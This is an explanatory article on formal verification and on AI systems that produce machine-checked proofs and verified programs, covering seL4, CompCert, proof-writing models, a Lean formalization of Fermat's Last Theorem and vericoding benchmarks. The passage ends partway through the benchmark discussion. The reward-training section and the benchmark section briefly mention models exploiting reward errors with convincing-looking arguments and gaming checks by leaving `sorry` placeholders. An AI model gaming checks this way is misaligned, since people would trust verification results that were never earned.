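# AI-generated proofs and verified code as a way to replace unverified software and AI components

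## What formal verification guarantees and what it cost by hand

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. A test checks the program on one input, while a proof covers every input, including those no tester thought of. According to *QED at Large*, a survey of the field by Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020), Alan Turing wrote such a proof on paper in 1949, and researchers have built tools to help with the work since the 1970s. Most software still has no such proof, including most of the operating systems, compilers and network code that other programs depend on.

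Much of the software in use is unverified, largely because specialists had to write proofs by hand, and a proof could run to more than twenty times the length of the program. AI systems now write proofs of this kind, so whether verified programs could replace unverified ones has become a practical question. The answer depends partly on what a proof covers and how much work the handwritten proofs took.

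### Specification, proof and trusted base

Verification starts from a formal specification, a statement in logic of what a program must do or must never do. Take a program that searches a sorted array *a* of *n* elements for a value *k* and returns a number *r*. Its specification has two clauses:

- if *r* ≥ 0, then *r* < *n* and *a*[*r*] = *k*;
- if *r* < 0, then *a*[*i*] ≠ *k* for every position *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

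Both clauses are needed. Without the second, a program that always returns −1 meets the specification.

The proof then derives these clauses step by step from the meaning of the program text. Such proofs are long and repetitive, and people tire of reading them, so researchers write machine-checked proofs, in which a computer checks every step. They use a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (called Coq until 2025). The user types short commands ("argue by induction", "apply this lemma"), and the assistant builds a detailed proof from them. A small component, the kernel, checks this proof against the rules of the logic. Errors elsewhere in the assistant can't let an invalid proof through, and the check is the same whether a person or a program wrote the commands.

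With automated program verifiers, such as Dafny and Verus, the programmer annotates the code with what must be true when each function starts and when it finishes. Each loop also gets an invariant, a statement that holds before and after every pass. The verifier translates the code and annotations into logical conditions, and a solver proves most of them automatically. When the solver fails, the programmer adds an intermediate step and tries again. This usually takes far less effort per line than using a proof assistant, but the user normally has to trust the solver and the program that translates code into conditions, both of which are large, because no small kernel re-checks their work. Ringer and colleagues cover only tools with such a kernel in their survey, so they exclude Dafny.

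Both kinds of tool leave something unproved. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a checked proof to establish what it claims: the specification, the kernel or solver, the model of how the machine behaves, and any other assumptions. A well-known bug shows why the machine model is included.

### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array. The program keeps two positions, `low` and `high`, that mark the range where the value could be. It repeatedly checks the middle element and discards the half that cannot contain the value. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, computed the middle as `(low + high) / 2`. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reports that this line was in use for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley had made the same mistake in his textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a binary search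 that he had tested and proved correct on paper, and it went unnoticed for two decades.

A Java `int` has 32 bits and can hold at most 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Suppose a binary search looks for the largest element in an array of 2³⁰ + 1 (1,073,741,825) elements, which is the last one. The search raises `low` until `low` and `high` both equal 1,073,741,824. Their sum is 2,147,483,648, one more than an `int` can hold, so it wraps round to −2,147,483,648. The program halves this and tries to read the array element at position −1,073,741,824. Java throws an exception; in C the result is unpredictable. Shorter arrays can't cause this overflow, because in an array of *n* elements neither `low` nor `high` exceeds *n* − 1, and 2(*n* − 1) fits in an `int` for every *n* up to 2³⁰.

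Ordinary tests have little chance of finding this fault. An array of ten elements is enough to exercise every line and branch, so tests can reach full coverage without triggering it. The fault depends almost entirely on the array's size. The smallest array of 32-bit integers that exposes it takes up more than four gigabytes, and nobody had arrays that large when Bentley wrote his book.

Somebody who tries to prove the program correct, with a tool that models 32-bit arithmetic, meets the problem at the addition. The tool demands a proof that

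low + high ≤ 2³¹ − 1.

The loop invariant gives 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ *n* − 1, and the type of the array length gives *n* ≤ 2³¹ − 1. Together these show only that low + high ≤ 2³² − 4, about twice the limit, so the programmer has to change the specification or the code before the proof can continue. The programmer can add *n* ≤ 2³⁰ to the specification as a precondition, but then every caller has to show that its array is short enough. Alternatively, the programmer can compute the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2`. The difference is then at most *n* − 1 and the result is at most `high`, so the subtraction and the addition both stay in range for any array length.

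Bentley's proof missed the bug because it treated the variables as whole numbers of unlimited size, for which the formula is right. *A survey of binary search* notes a long argument over whether the bug belongs to the algorithm or to the integer type. In the terms used above, it belongs to the trusted base, because the proof relied on a machine model that nobody had written down and that no real machine matched. Bloch's first correction for C had a similar flaw. It added two signed numbers, and in 2008 a reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the result undefined when such a sum overflows.

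Bloch concluded that programmers have to test a program even after proving it correct. He is clearly right about paper proofs that deal with idealised integers. A machine-checked proof against an accurate model would have caught this bug, but people still have to check that the model is accurate by reading and testing it.

### seL4: twenty person-years for 8,700 lines

Two projects from the 2000s showed that formal verification works on real systems software, and they are still the standard reference for how much work it takes. One is seL4, a microkernel, which is the core of an operating system reduced to essentials such as memory protection, scheduling and message passing. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. (This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of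 assembly code, with about 200,000 lines of Isabelle proof. The proof covers about 7,500 of the C lines, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The proof does not cover the startup code.

The team worked with descriptions at three levels. The top level is an abstract specification of 4,900 lines that states what each system call does. The middle level is an executable specification of 13,000 lines that fixes the data structures and algorithms. The team generated it from a prototype written in Haskell. The bottom level is the C code. The team proved that each lower level does only what the level above it permits, a property called *refinement*. It follows that the C code never crashes, dereferences a null pointer or enters an endless loop, and that no malformed request from a user program can subvert it. These guarantees assume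 that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware are correct.

Before verification began in earnest, testing and use in student projects had found 16 defects in the C code. Verification found another 144. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update, and many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

The fullest account of the cost is *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), by the same team:

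| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, frameworks and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Later: proof for a faster message path | 0.4 |
| Later: proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
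| Later: proof that the compiled binary matches the C code | 2 |

The correctness proof took 20.5 of these person-years, which is where the usual figure of twenty comes from. In calendar time, design and proof together ran from April 2005 to July 2009. Some sources give a figure of about 25 person-years, which includes designing, documenting and programming the kernel.

The kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a second kernel of the same kind would need 8 person-years in all, or $127 per line, because the tools already existed. By an industry rule of thumb, conventional certification at a high security level costs about $1,000 per line, and it gives weaker assurance. The team's *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) puts the cost of seL4 at two to three times that of a comparable kernel without any proof.

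It holds for a small program, though, and the same text reports from experience that effort grows roughly with the square of the size. If that rule held, a system ten times as large as seL4 would need about 1,100 person-years, a hundred times the 11 that went into the seL4-specific specifications and proofs. The growth comes largely from invariants, which are properties that every operation in the kernel must preserve. The team proved more than 150 of them, for example that every reference the kernel may still use points to an object of the expected type. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the proof from the abstract to the executable specification.

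They also make changes laborious. Klein and colleagues found that local optimisations took little effort to re-verify, and that a new system call that bundled existing ones took a day to build and less than a week to prove. But when they added a new kind of access right that the kernel creates and deletes while running, a change to less than 5% of the code, the proof needed about one more person-year. Hardly anybody outside a few research groups could have done that much work for a product that changes every month. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), a paper on AI-written proofs for seL4, still calls the human effort "prohibitively high" for industrial projects.

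### CompCert: a compiler with a proof

A compiler translates source code into machine code, and an error in it can spoil a program that was correct as written. CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues built at the French institute Inria, translates most of the C language and comes with a proof in Coq that the translation preserves meaning. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, writes *S* for the source program, *C* for the compiled code and *B* for a behaviour that an outside observer could see, such as a sequence of inputs and outputs. The property is then

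*S* safe ⇒ (for every *B*: *C* shows *B* ⇒ *S* may show *B*).

"Safe" means that the source program never performs an undefined operation, such as reading beyond the end of an array. The theorem doesn't cover programs that do. It also doesn't guarantee that the compiler will accept a given program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though it would be useless.

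Published figures for the effort of verifying CompCert differ because the compiler grew. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) reports 37,000 lines of Coq and about 2 person-years for the part that generates machine code from an intermediate language. For the whole chain from C to PowerPC assembly language in the 2009 version, Leroy gives 42,000 lines, only 14% of which are the compiler itself, and about 3 person-years. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reports 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, and *CompCert* (Leroy, Blazy and colleagues, 2016) reports 100,000 lines and 6 person-years for a version with more optimisations and support for three processor families.

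Outside testing provides evidence that CompCert's proof made it more reliable. Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler errors, found 79 bugs in the widely used compiler GCC and 202 in its rival LLVM. Ringer and colleagues report that it found none in the verified parts of CompCert. The parser, assembler and linker around that verified core had no proofs. Leroy lists them among the things still to be trusted, along with Coq itself and the tools that turn the Coq text into a running program. He worries least about Coq. He considers the most delicate item to be whether the formal definition of C agrees with the C that programmers actually use, which is the midpoint problem on a larger scale.

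### Why unverified systems persist

Cost was not the only obstacle to replacing unverified software. If it had been, CompCert should have displaced other C compilers for the processors it supports, because its proof was already paid for and anyone could download the sources free of charge. It found users in safety-critical work such as flight control, but most C programmers stayed with the compilers they had.

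Users had reasons to keep their unverified software. On PowerPC and ARM processors, Leroy and colleagues measured CompCert's output as about 10% slower than GCC's at the lowest optimisation level they compared and 20% slower at the highest. CompCert also lacked a few features of C, and its earlier versions had only rudimentary support for debugging. A manufacturer in a regulated industry must also justify each tool to the authorities, and has usually already done so for the one it uses. Moving a product from Linux to seL4 is a larger step than changing compilers, because the product's drivers and services depend on Linux.

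Economists call it lock-in when a design persists because switching costs too much, even where people know a better one. Users learn how a system behaves, other programs come to rely on its quirks, and companies hire for the skills it needs. Fewer people have the skills to write proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, guesses that a few hundred people in the world can write proofs like seL4's, and adds that the developers who would pay for them seldom bear the cost of the bugs.

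A rough inequality separates the two obstacles. Let *B* be the benefit that the decision-maker expects from a verified replacement, *P* the cost of producing it (specification, code and proof) and *S* the cost of switching to it. Replacement makes sense when

*B* > *P* + *S*.

When people wrote proofs by hand, *P* was often so large that nobody needed to consider *S*. AI can reduce the largest part of *P*, which is the work of writing proofs. For seL4, the abstract specification took four person-months and the proofs built on it took 11 person-years. A proof checker's kernel can check such proofs without trusting their author. In February 2026, a developer of CertiRocq, another verified compiler, had an AI agent write a 7,800-line correctness proof in about four days. A comparable proof had taken the developer several months by hand, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked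 Proofs* (2026). The agent had that earlier proof as a model, and the developer stepped in when it got stuck, so the comparison overstates the agent's advantage, though the gap is still wide.

The hypothesis is that AI lowers the cost of verified replacement enough to undo the lock-in. Cheaper proofs alone would not establish this, because if *S* is larger than *B*, even a free proof changes nothing, and CompCert suggests that this is common. AI may also reduce *S*, since agents can port the surrounding code and write adapters, but retraining staff and recertifying a product are only partly programming tasks. Strong evidence for the hypothesis would be verified components that replace existing ones in running systems and stay in use.

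### Three routes from unverified to verified

How much switching there is to pay for depends on the route, and the binary search can illustrate all three.

*Verification in place* means proving properties of existing code without rewriting it. Someone verifying Bloch's Java method this way would find that the proof works only for arrays of up to 2³⁰ elements, and would either record that limit or correct the one line responsible. Users notice nothing, so switching takes almost no effort. The proof is harder, though, because the original programmers did not write the code with proof in mind. The seL4 team did. They kept interrupts mostly disabled inside the kernel and avoided most concurrency, partly to make the proof feasible, and still made 54 changes to the C code to make the proof easier.

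A *verified rewrite* is a new implementation, with a proof, that replaces an old one. Its developers can choose a language and structure that suit verification, as the seL4 and CompCert developers did, but they must preserve the behaviour that existing users rely on, documented or not, and this requires all of *S*. Such a rewrite is possible when the system's owner wants it badly enough. For example, DARPA, the American military's research agency, later paid to put seL4 into military aircraft under its HACMS programme.

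With a *verified guard*, the old, unproved component stays in place, and a small proved component checks each of its results before anything else can use them. Java's binary search suits this approach because its results are easy to check, however it found them. If the search reports a position, the guard compares the element there with the value. If the search reports that the value is absent, it also returns the place where the value would belong. In a sorted array, the guard then needs only two comparisons to confirm that the element before that place is smaller than the value and the element after it is larger.

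CompCert contains a guard of this kind. It assigns variables to processor registers with a graph-colouring procedure that Leroy considered hard to prove correct, so he left the procedure unverified and instead proved correct a simple checker for its results. If a check fails, compilation stops. He shows that, in general, an unverified compiler combined with a verified checker gives guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler, and the approach is worthwhile when the checker is smaller and simpler than the thing it checks. A guard cannot supply a right answer when the component it checks doesn't produce one. On an array of 2³⁰ + 1 elements, the guarded search still fails to find the last one, and in C the bad read could crash the whole program before the guard can check anything, unless the search runs in isolation.

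## How AI systems produce machine-checked proofs

AI systems that write proofs work like CompCert's register allocation, in which a verified checker validates the output of an unverified allocator. A language model, which often makes mistakes, generates a proof, and the kernel of a proof assistant accepts or rejects it. Since nobody has to trust the model, its developers can let it fail thousands of times and train it on the attempts that succeed.

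### The propose-and-check loop

The corrected midpoint formula from the binary search is enough to show the loop at work. For whole numbers with low ≤ high, the theorem to prove is

low + (high − low)/2 ≤ high,

where the division rounds down.

1. The model receives this statement in Lean's notation and proposes a proof. Suppose it tries the single command `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities.
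2. The command fails, because `linarith` treats the rounded half as an unknown number. Lean returns an error message that shows the known facts and the goal that remains.
3. The model reads the message and tries `omega`, a command for whole-number arithmetic that also covers division by a fixed number.
4. This time Lean builds a detailed proof and the kernel accepts it. The developers can now add the theorem and its proof to the training data.

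Longer proofs take many more rounds, and models often build them from an outline. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands for a missing proof. A model can write the main steps, put `sorry` after each one, and use Lean to check that the steps together would prove the theorem. The model then replaces each `sorry` with a proof, one at a time, and the full proof is finished when none remain.

Accepted proofs can improve the model in two ways. In *expert iteration*, the developers run the model on problems it has not yet solved, train it on the proofs that Lean accepts, and repeat. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces a batch of attempts. Each attempt receives a reward of 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't, and the training procedure makes high-reward attempts more likely.

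Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe both methods for a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In each round of reinforcement learning, the model wrote 32 proofs for each of 256 theorems, and the procedure compared each proof with the others for the same theorem. Leaving out a scaling factor, the signal for proof *i* is its reward minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*₃₂)/32.

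If Lean accepts 4 of the 32 proofs, the average is 1/8, so each accepted proof gets a signal of +7/8 and each rejected one gets −1/8. If Lean rejects all 32, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. The team therefore chose theorems that were hard but possible for the model to prove.

An exact checker is a good source of rewards because training exploits any error in the reward. If people or another model grade the proofs, training favours whatever earns high grades, including arguments that only look convincing. Tests are a stricter measure for programs, but Bloch's binary search passed its tests and was still wrong. When Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows unless Lean itself has a fault. Checking also needs no human labour and works for theorems that nobody has proved before, so the supply of human-written proofs doesn't limit training.

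The reward has two weaknesses. It carries little information, since a proof with one wrong step earns the same zero as nonsense. It also depends only on the statement as written, so if someone mistranslates a problem into Lean, a proof of the wrong statement still earns full reward. This does little harm in training, where the model can still practise on a mistranslated problem, but it matters a great deal when the statement is supposed to describe a program that people will use.

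### From AlphaProof to general coding agents

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go, to search through possible proof steps in Lean. People had written too little mathematics in Lean to train on, so the developers adapted a Gemini model to translate about one million ordinary-language problems into Lean, which produced 80 million formal statements, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, so it could earn a reward even when a translation produced a false one.

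In July 2024 AlphaProof attempted the six very hard problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system kept training during the contest for the most difficult problems, generating millions of variants of a problem and learning from those until it could prove the original. AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours (Google DeepMind, *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems*,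 2024).

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from April 2025, relied more on splitting problems into steps. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, planned the proof in ordinary language and wrote the plan as a Lean outline, with `sorry` in place of each step's proof. A much smaller model then tried to prove the steps one by one and could use the earlier steps as known facts. When it proved them all, Ren and colleagues joined the pieces into a complete proof and attached the large model's reasoning. They trained the final model on a few hundred such examples, all for problems the small model could not solve without splitting them up, before starting reinforcement learning. Early in reinforcement learning, they also penalised proofs that dropped steps from the plan, which raised accuracy on long proofs.

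The final model proved 82.4% of the theorems in the test half of MiniF2F, a set of mostly competition problems, with 32 attempts at each. Increasing the attempts 256-fold, to 8,192, raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points to 88.9%. The model solved only 49 of 658 problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a harder contest for university students.

Both systems prove theorems that somebody else has stated. Formalizing a theory involves much more, including choosing definitions, breaking large claims into lemmas, and finding out why a lemma can't be proved as it stands. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a 2025 account by a researcher at a formal methods company, reports that specialized provers gave no real help with these tasks, but that Claude Code did. Claude Code is Anthropic's general coding agent, which can read and edit files and run programs. When the researcher had it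 formalize an old paper on reasoning about concurrent programs, it ran Lean itself, read the errors and corrected its proofs, usually over several rounds. It improved noticeably after the researcher installed a tool that let it inspect the unfinished goals inside a proof.

The agent still needed close supervision. It sometimes repeated the same failed fix, especially after a change to a basic definition. Its worst errors were misconceptions that caused no error message. The agent wrote them into code comments and later relied on those comments. The researcher thought these rare cases had probably made the work take longer than it would have by hand. The 2,535 lines of Lean completed about half of the plan.

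### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* for any *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. A reviewer had found a gap in his earlier version, and closing it took about a year. Since 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led a project to formalize a proof in Lean. The project has funding for five years, and Buzzard planned in that time only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s.

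Anthropic's AI system Claude wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August 2026, and Anthropic published it that September. Dozens of agents worked in parallel, all running a general-purpose internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They produced about six billion output tokens (the word fragments a language model writes). The proof has about 13 million lines, including about 2.5 million lines of generated boilerplate, and is more than five times as long as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. The agents proved some 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final theorem depends on 29,511 of them.

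According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, but wrote no other mathematics or Lean during the run. The agents relied on a great deal of earlier human work. They followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from an earlier formalization of a special case. Unlike recent AI work on the Riemann hypothesis, the result contains no new mathematics. In his blog post *FLT* (Xena, 2026), Buzzard says that mathematicians learn essentially nothing from it about the theorem, whose proof he was already 99.9% sure of, but a lot about how much existing mathematics machines can now formalize.

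Buzzard also compiled the files himself and ran a tool called comparator, which checks that a proof establishes exactly the intended statement. Anthropic had done the same, and had also checked every declaration with a second, independently written kernel. The intended statement of this theorem is easy to settle because it needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Mathlib already contained a version for comparison.

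### Why the first attempts failed

Claude's earlier attempts at the theorem made some progress and then stalled. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, adds that the agents duplicated one another's work. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab had built with colleagues for this kind of project.

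*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that arise when many agents fill in the `sorry` placeholders in a shared set of files. When one agent changes a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other's work. A central reviewer can merge their changes one at a time, but becomes a bottleneck when there are thousands of agents.

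Prove2Me stores the statement of each theorem separately from its proof. Suppose an agent can prove a theorem *T* from two lemmas, *A* and *B*, that nobody has proved yet. It posts *A* and *B* as new statements and submits a proof of *T* that imports them. Lean checks this proof against the two statements alone, which establishes

(*A* and *B*) ⇒ *T*.

Other agents can now work on *A* without compiling *T* or having any information about it. They may split *A* further in the same way. Once agents have proved both lemmas, the platform marks *T* as proved. Nobody can edit a statement after posting it, so later work can't invalidate the proof of *T*.

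The result is a dependency graph, with Fermat's Last Theorem at the top and unproved statements at the bottom. An agent that has lost track of its work can check the graph to see what remains to be done. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for an existing lemma before they write a new one.

Each check covers only one step, so the graph must be checked separately. If *A* relied on *B* and *B* on *A*, Lean could accept both proofs even though neither lemma had been established. After the run, the team therefore recompiled every proof independently of Prove2Me, and a day later compiled them all together as one project, in which such a circle can't occur.

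Lean won't accept a proof of a false lemma, but agents can waste days looking for one. Other agents usually reviewed a statement before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several that were false as written. On the ninth day, agents corrected one such error, and less than three hours later they had proved the whole branch above it. On the last day, a false lemma passed one review, but a second agent caught it by computing a case that the first reviewer had only argued about.

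The change of platform is a plausible explanation for the success, but Anthropic did not publish a controlled comparison. Tianyi Peng, who started the Fermat project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group behind Prove2Me, so the main accounts of the platform's value come from people with a stake in it. Chen and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the platform from that of better models in their own, smaller projects. The platform also did not eliminate duplicated work. According to an assessment that Claude wrote and Anthropic published with the proof, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are word-for-word copies of declarations elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files.

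### What the run cost

Anthropic gives the number of tokens but no price, and the model was not on sale. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, had a list price of $25 per million output tokens when it came out in November 2025. At that price the output would cost

6,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $150,000,

or about $5 for each theorem in the final proof. At $75 per million, the list price of the older Claude Opus 4.1, it would cost $450,000, or about $15 per theorem. These figures are arithmetic, and they leave out everything except output. Agents reread files and messages at every step, so the input may have cost as much again or more. The machines that ran Lean are extra too: one clean build of the finished proof takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores.

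Buzzard received £1 million for his five-year project and wonders on his blog, Xena, whether Anthropic spent more. His grant also pays for additions to Mathlib and a guide for exploring the modern proof, which Anthropic's run did not produce.

Smaller projects give an idea of the range. Chen and colleagues list several that volunteers completed on Prove2Me in the summer of 2026, next to an earlier project in which a single organisation ran a swarm of agents:

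| Project | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook, central swarm | 130,000 | 30,000 | 7 | $100,000, at metered prices |
| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400, for subscriptions |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200, for subscriptions |

The swarm used an older model, the books differ in difficulty, and the price of a flat-rate subscription doesn't show the provider's computing costs. Even so, the table shows that an individual with a consumer subscription can now take on a formalization that recently needed an institution's budget.

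### From theorems to programs

The same loop works for software without changes. A kernel checks a claim about a C function just as it checks a claim about prime numbers, and a dependency graph can divide a proof about a program just as it divides a mathematical proof. The training transfers less directly, because AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 trained on mathematics in Lean, while the proofs of seL4 and CompCert are in Isabelle and Rocq. General coding agents depend less on one language, as the proof for the CertiRocq compiler showed.

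Program proofs also have a different shape. They tend to be long and shallow, with a great many cases and few deep ideas. In a kernel like seL4, *m* operations and *k* invariants give rise to about

*m* × *k*

separate claims. If both numbers grow in step with the size of the program, the number of claims grows with its square, which fits the seL4 team's experience of effort. Many of these claims are routine, and agents can work on them in parallel without getting tired or bored. This is probably where AI saves the most labour.

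Finding the invariants is harder to automate. If an invariant is too weak to imply the specification, or if some operation breaks it, someone must change it and revisit the proofs that use it. The Fermat agents could follow a published argument that mathematicians had examined for thirty years. Most programs have no such argument to follow, and often nobody has written down why the code works.

The definitions are also specific to each project. Number theorists share definitions, many of which are in Mathlib, but a verified kernel needs its own definitions of threads, messages and access rights, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training. In the Galois experiment, which dealt with a theory about programs, more than 60% of the Lean code was definitions. Galois trusts the checked theorems but is much less confident in the formalization as a whole, because only a careful audit could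 show that the definitions mean what they should. An error in an intermediate definition could not weaken a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, since the theorem's statement uses none of the intermediate definitions, but an error in any line of seL4's abstract specification can change what its theorem means.

Software also changes after it has been verified, so its proofs need repair. Even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement has been fixed since about 1637, needed repairs when its tools changed. Updating from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of those needed individual repair, according to Anthropic's published assessment. A product with monthly releases would need such repairs constantly, for changes to its own code as well as to its tools. If a change doesn't affect the specification, an agent can repair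 the proofs and the kernel can check them, so nobody has to read the new versions.

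## Writing new programs together with their proofs

In verified code generation, an AI system writes a new program together with its proof, so it can choose a design that is easy to prove correct. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) calls this *vericoding*, as opposed to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from a loose description with no proof that it is correct. In vericoding, the model receives a formal specification and must return a program with a machine-checked proof that the program meets it. Some benchmarks, such as CLEVER, also require the model to write the specification.

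### A task and its proof

One of the tasks that Bursuc and colleagues set is to add two binary numbers of any length. Each number is a list of digits with the lowest digit first, and the specification defines its value by

value(empty list) = 0,
value(*d* followed by *rest*) = *d* + 2 · value(*rest*).

The result must contain only zeros and ones, and for inputs *v* and *w* it must satisfy

value(result) = value(*v*) + value(*w*).

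Carrying doesn't appear in the specification, so the model has to come up with it. Suppose it writes the usual loop, which adds the digits from lowest to highest and keeps a carry *c*. The proof then needs a loop invariant. After *i* digits,

value(output so far) + 2ⁱ · *c* = value(first *i* digits of *v*) + value(first *i* digits of *w*).

The next pass adds digits *a* and *b* and the carry *c* to get *s*, writes the remainder of *s* divided by 2, and carries the quotient. Since *s* equals the remainder plus twice the quotient, the invariant still holds after *i* + 1 digits.

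In Dafny, the model writes the loop and the invariant, and the solver tries to prove that every pass preserves the invariant. The model will probably have to add a lemma, because the definition of value takes digits from the front of a list while the loop adds them at the back. In Lean, the model normally has to write the proof itself, including the induction, the lemmas and most of the steps between them. The model can save work by replacing the loop with a recursive function that follows the definition of value, so that the program and the induction have the same structure. Bursuc and colleagues let the model make this kind of change, since it could revise the program as well as the proof after a failed attempt. Verus also has a solver, but it works on Rust programs, so the model must also satisfy Rust's strict memory rules.

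### Success rates in three languages

The benchmark, published in September 2025, contains 12,504 specifications, and the experiments used the 10,868 that passed quality checks. The specifications come from programming exercises, library documentation and earlier benchmarks, and most are for a single function. Off-the-shelf models usually had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The test rejected solutions that used known tricks, such as leaving the placeholder `sorry` in a Lean proof.

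The success rates in the first column of the table below are not quite comparable across languages, because 4,006 of the 6,368 Lean tasks had no Dafny or Verus version. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues) removed this difference by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with identical requirements, in all three languages.

| Language | 10,868 mostly small tasks | 77 classical algorithms |
|---|---|---|
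| Dafny | 82% | 40.3% (31 algorithms) |
| Verus | 44% | 24.7% (19 algorithms) |
| Lean | 27% | 7.8% (6 algorithms) |

The languages rank in the same order in both columns, so the choice of language matters. According to Zhao and colleagues, Dafny lets a model concentrate on its program's logic, while in Verus and Lean models get stuck on syntax and semantic errors. Repeated repair tripled the success rate of Google's Gemini 3 in Dafny, but the open model GPT-OSS soon stopped improving.

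Newer results have improved on the Lean baseline. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, an MIT thesis, Yao (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean specifications as an agent that could search Mathlib. It solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task. Yao had first repeated the original method with current models, without letting them reason at length, and found little change for the closed American ones, so much of the improvement came from letting the model work longer and with better tools. The 423 tasks are only part of the original set, so the rise from 27% to 95% isn't an exact measure of progress, but single functions in Lean are no longer a hard test. On a larger scale, *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reports that a Microsoft team used language models to verify about 50 textbook algorithms and data structures in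 F\*, another language with a solver, and produced over 100,000 lines of proof in weeks.

Explicit proofs can help an agent. In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) asked an agent to build an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. Within 30 minutes and without human help, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the core in 1,859 lines of Rocq, proved it correct, and used a tool to convert it to C++. A run with Dafny did not finish verification in the same time. Fang and Xiong explain that Rocq shows the remaining goal when a proof fails, while Dafny's solver often timed out and gave the agent little useful feedback.

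This was a single comparison, the agent wrote its own specifications, and the proof doesn't cover the conversion to C++. Still, the comparison suggests that Dafny's advantage shrinks when an agent can make good use of feedback. Lean's automation is also improving. Slides from June 2026 by Lean's developers describe `grind`, a command modelled on modern solvers whose proofs the kernel can check. If such tools keep improving, programmers may no longer have to choose between a solver's convenience and a small trusted base.

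### Whole repositories

Real programs consist of many functions that depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write and verify such programs. The benchmark has 43 Lean repositories, each with several modules. The researchers adapted 30 from popular Python libraries and 13 from projects in Dafny, Verus and Rocq, covering areas such as blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures. The agent receives the function types and the specifications, and has to write the functions and prove that they meet all the specifications.

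A bank ledger serves as a small example. For every account *id* and ledger *L*, one specification requires

exists(*id*, *L*) = false ⇒ balance(*id*, create(*id*, *L*)) = 0.

In words, a newly created account has a balance of zero. The statement involves three functions, so if the agent rewrites any of them, it may have to repair the proof.

The benchmark has 43 repositories, with 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, an average of 63 per repository. An agent solves a repository only if it proves all of its specifications, because any unproved one could hide a bug. The best of four model configurations solved 27 repositories. All four failed on the same ten repositories, even when the agents received working code and only had to prove it correct.

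The pattern of failures is informative. If an agent proved each specification with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it would complete an average repository with probability

0.95⁶³ ≈ 0.04.

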